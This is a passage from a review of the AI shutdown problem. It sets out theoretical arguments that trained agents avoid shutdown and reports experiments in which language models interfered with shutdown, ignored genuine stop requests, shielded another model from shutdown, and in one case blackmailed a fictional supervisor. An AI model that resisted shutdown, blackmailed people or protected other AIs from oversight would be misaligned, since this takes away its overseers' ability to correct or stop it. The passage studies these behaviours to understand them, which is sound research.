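Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises reward subject to all three requirements. Designers would need to know the human's utility function to apply it directly, since vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for her. If they knew that function, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have little need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. Under Hudson's Corrigibility Transformation, whether the agent keeps people informed and makes shutdown harmless depends on its original goal.

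Carey and Everitt point out that cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that the system should ideally hand back control responsibly. But an orderly shutdown takes time, and the agent stays in control until it is complete. If the robot needs two steps to put down the tank, a faulty one could use them to disable its switch. Therefore, either the shutdown module that Carey wants programmers to verify would have to carry out the whole procedure itself, or the robot would need a mechanical brake that holds the tank when the power is off.

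## Do trained systems act as if shutdown were a loss to avoid?

Most of the arguments so far concern agents that maximise a known reward. Language models and other trained systems may not work like this, because rewarding a system in training does not necessarily make it pursue that reward afterwards. Clark considers it an open empirical question whether today's most capable systems internally represent shutdown as a loss. To investigate, theorists have asked which goals training permits, and experimenters have told language models to stop in the middle of a task.

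### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the fact that different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end both belong to the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal.

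Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random and then enters a new state. From there it can shut down, which gives a reward $r_{\text{off}}$ once and ends the run, or move among other states it never visited in training. Let $s$ be one such state that the agent can keep returning to, $r_s$ the reward for $s$, and $V_s$ the expected number of visits to $s$, with later visits discounted. The proof has three steps.

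1. If the learned goal favours shutdown, $r_{\text{off}}$ is at least $V_s r_s$. When the discount factor is high enough, $V_s$ is above 1, so $r_{\text{off}}$ is larger than $r_s$.
2. Swap the two rewards. The new goal fits the training equally well, because the agent visited neither state.
3. Shutting down now earns $r_s$, while returning to $s$ again and again earns $V_s r_{\text{off}}$, which is more. The agent therefore avoids shutdown.

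If there are $n$ such states, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals. Suppose the operators move the robot to a new building with nine rooms, and it can stay in any of them from the next step on. At a discount factor of 0.9, $V_s$ is 10 for each room, so the robot avoids shutdown under at least 90% of the goals. If it could be in a given room only on every third step, $V_s$ would be about 3.0. With the same restriction and a discount factor of 0.5, $V_s$ would be 0.29, and the swap would no longer establish this bound.

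The strength of the effect also depends on how the model represents being off. Suppose there is only one room, and the learned goal assigns the room and the off state rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the off state gives its reward only once, the robot prefers shutdown 5% of the time. If it gives the reward at every step, as in the designs that give the off state a credit, the robot prefers shutdown half the time.

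Krakovna and Kramar assume, for simplicity, that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set, and that the agent never receives a negative reward. They also assume that it cares enough about the future and can't return from the new state to any state it knows from training. Negative rewards could make shutdown attractive, as they do for the agents studied by Martin and colleagues.

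### Does training really leave the goal open?

David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the assumption of a randomly chosen goal is implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake, even though the situation is new. Trained systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A system that has learned to honour requests to stop may therefore do so in new situations too.

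But a system can learn general features that are the wrong ones, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned a feature that carried over to new levels. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that systems trained on a broad range of text are less likely to make this kind of error.

The argument for shutdown avoidance can still hold when some goals are more likely than others. In the building with nine rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has nine twins. Training would have to make that goal nine times as likely as each twin to give the robot an even chance of accepting shutdown, and 81 times as likely to give it a 90% chance. Training on many shutdown requests might achieve this, and Thorstad agrees that including them would be sensible if current training contains few.

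Gunter and colleagues give a reason to expect good behaviour to carry over to similar situations. They treat a language model as a fixed policy whose states are numerical representations of text, and prove a limit on how much its probability of shutting down can fall when the input changes slightly. A developer could use this limit to estimate how much less safe a model becomes when real inputs differ a little from test inputs. The limit gives little assurance when the inputs differ greatly, as in the case Krakovna and Kramar study.

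### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad also questions what Thornley's theorems show about danger. In the first theorem, an agent that prefers to stay on tries to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad compares this agent to a dog that would rather eat something unpleasant in its mouth than drop it, but would rather obey its owner if asked to drop it.

As in the off-switch game, a request can change what an agent believes about its plan. Suppose a robot thinks that continuing is worth 10 if all goes well but has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. Continuing is then worth about 9 on average. If an urgent request to stop raises the robot's estimate of that chance to 2%, continuing is worth about −10, and the robot prefers to be off. An agent may also care about respecting people's wishes. It then isn't indifferent between obeying a request and obstructing it, which violates one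 of Thornley's conditions.

Thorstad questions the claim that agents will resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Such a catastrophe would set back most goals that involve people. Deriving the claim from the theorems would therefore require showing that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or care very little about them. Thorstad finds no such argument in Thornley's paper or in Krakovna and Kramar's.

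This reply is strongest once someone has made a request. The robot in the running example disables its switch in the first step, before its operators ask for anything. An agent that is certain of a wrong goal may also treat the request as a mistake, as the faulty robot does in Carey's game. Under Thornley's theorems, agents in these cases still have a motive to interfere, and this could do serious harm without threatening everyone's survival.

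### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known test of this motive in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave 13 language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. According to ScienceAlert, 8 of the 13 models interfered with the shutdown at least once across 1,000 trials without instructions about it, and 6 did so when instructed to allow it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless the experimenters told them to avoid it.

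Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they were not instructed to allow it. Adding that instruction cut resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the experimenters added that the model should comply even if its task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. When they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2%.

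These rates come from tests that put the instruction to allow shutdown in the user's message. When the experimenters moved it to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, Grok 4's rate of resistance rose to 97%, and most of the other models also became more likely to resist. This is surprising because the system prompt is supposed to have more authority.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophic danger, because it comes from a single, harmless task and most of the resistance that persisted under clear instructions came from one model. The results do show that some trained systems have interfered with a shutdown, even when explicitly told to allow it.

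### Were the instructions unclear?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* suggests that the models may have resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had told them both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without always making clear which mattered more. The DeepMind team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes with each version of the instructions. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, which is stricter than Palisade's measure of successful interference.

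| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with notice that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully. When Gemini failed to comply despite the instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the test gives little evidence of a wish to survive, though it doesn't rule out a mild one.

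Palisade's researchers don't attribute the behaviour mainly to a survival drive either. In an update quoted in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, they say the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put tasks before instructions. They answer the charge of ambiguity by saying that stricter wording often reduced resistance without eliminating it, and that models will often face conflicting instructions in real use. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions and confirmed that they worked less well than its own. Both teams found that compliance depends heavily on wording.

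Unclear instructions and instrumental reasoning can both contribute to shutdown resistance. One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that a model may recognise that staying on helps with its task but give more weight to a clear order. Developers could then fix each case with an instruction without removing the underlying reasoning. A team member replies that the model's aim of finishing one assigned task, combined with obedience, explains the results without any general tendency to stay on.

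The theory doesn't require a general tendency to resist shutdown, since the robot disables its switch only to protect its future reward. If its work were finished and no more reward were available, it would lose nothing by shutting down. The theory therefore predicts that an agent whose only goal is the task will comply fully once the task is done, although we would expect the same from a model that simply follows its instructions in order.

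### Temporary and permanent shutdown

The most informative comparison for the theory of traps is between a shutdown the agent can come back from and one it can't. In one condition of Palisade's follow-up work, researchers told the models they would never run again. TRT World reports that resistance was more frequent in this condition. Landymore, in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”*, adds that the researchers thought the dramatic wording might have made the models infer that the situation was fictional. Neither report gives a rate. According to Landymore, models also resisted when the researchers made clear that only the computer environment would be turned off, so resistance didn't require a threat to the model itself.

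The DeepMind test combined the threat of being wiped and replaced with a very clear instruction, which limits what its apparently contrary result shows about permanence. Compliance was already 100% without the threat, so the test could only have detected an effect strong enough to override that instruction. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, a failure rate above about 0.3% is unlikely. This is good evidence that clear instructions worked in this setting, but it doesn't show how permanence affects a model whose instructions leave room for choice. Testing that would have required adding the threat to the conditions with 7% or 84% compliance.

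### Shutdown requests in recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested more recent models in a wider range of situations. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each recording short, inserted a shutdown request and observed the model's response. The recordings came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. With seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six kinds of request and ten positions for inserting it, they ran 63,000 tests. A model could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from its trusted operator.

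Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table gives each model's Terminal-Bench results with and without the signature check. The last column shows a separate test in which Biyani and colleagues hid an unauthorised request in the data the model was reading, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped by a hidden request |
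|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A refusal can be sensible caution when anyone might have sent the message. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. But doubts about the sender can't explain every case, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

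Some results suggest that unfinished work contributes to non-compliance. Models prioritized the task in 22.0% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench and 25.8% on SWE-chat. In all three sources, non-compliance was lowest when models were told that the task had been cancelled. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, and more responses included the claim that the work was almost finished. An agent that discounts later rewards and earns its reward on completion would behave this way. On Terminal-Bench, however, non-compliance peaked in the middle and fell towards the end.

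These explanations come from what the models wrote, and a separate model sorted them into categories. Biyani and colleagues caution that the explanations don't establish the underlying motive, and the models gave no reason in about half of their non-compliant responses on SWE-bench. None of the six requests specified whether the model would run again. The models also had no way to prevent a request from arriving, so a model that would disable its switch in advance if given the chance could score as fully compliant.

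### Could models be imitating survival?

Language models learn from human writing, much of which describes people, animals and fictional machines trying to stay alive. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that training a model on responses that defend its continued operation can lead it to argue against its own replacement in new situations. In one, the model was a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. A judge scored its self-preserving arguments 8 out of 10, though the model neither refused nor deceived anyone.

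Models have also protected other models. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment at two University of California campuses in which Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of another model, with which it had a good history, in 99.7% of trials. The prompts didn't stress the importance of any task. The loss of its own future reward wouldn't explain this, because Gemini would have stayed on. In a later article, Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggest models may be copying the human tendency to protect others. They also consider a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation.

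Evidence about the effect of training is mixed. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a greater desire to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. This suggests that copying text from the first stage of training doesn't fully explain the expressed desire. But a model's stated preference may not predict its behavior, and the human feedback could have rewarded lifelike answers.

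It is especially hard to tell why a model resists shutdown when the test scenario is dramatic. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action. The model may therefore have been solving the problem the experimenters set rather than protecting itself. The review concludes that current evidence isn't enough to distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler patterns of behavior that the scenario triggers.

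### An experiment that would separate the causes

The experiments don't separate three possible causes: a wish to finish the task, imitation of text about survival, and a learned tendency to avoid irreversible outcomes. In most of them, shutdown would leave the task unfinished, and the notice of a permanent shutdown came in dramatic language. An experiment could vary these features independently. If only one cause were at work, the model should respond as follows:

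| Condition | Unfinished work | Imitation of survival | Avoidance of irreversible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary shutdown that makes the task fail | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| Permanent shutdown in plain words, while another system finishes the task | Complies | Complies | Resists |
| The same shutdown in dramatic words | Complies | Resists | Resists |
| Order to delete a useless file for good, after the task is finished | Complies | Complies | Resists |

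The instructions would have to be written so that models still sometimes resist shutdown. If 16% of episodes failed under a temporary shutdown, as in the DeepMind test with a plain instruction to allow it, 1,000 episodes per condition would usually be enough to detect a rise to 21% under a permanent one. Researchers could also vary whether the model is told it will restart in a minute, in a day or never. A model that weighs lost time as the robot does should resist more as the delay grows, whereas one that reacts only to the idea of death should resist mainly when there is no restart.

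The predictions for imitation are the least certain, because even a plain description of permanent shutdown may resemble a story about survival. A design from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) would help. In it, a model judges whether a better system should replace an existing one, first as the existing system, then as the replacement and finally as a neutral judge. If the model objects only in the first role, its view of the two systems' performance can't be the reason.

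A more direct test would train otherwise identical models with and without text about machines that fear shutdown, and with and without tasks in which some mistakes are final. If models resisted permanent shutdown only after training on tasks with final mistakes, trap avoidance would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to mention the possible shutdown early and place the off switch within the model's reach, as Biyani and colleagues suggest, to see whether the model acts before anyone asks it to stop.
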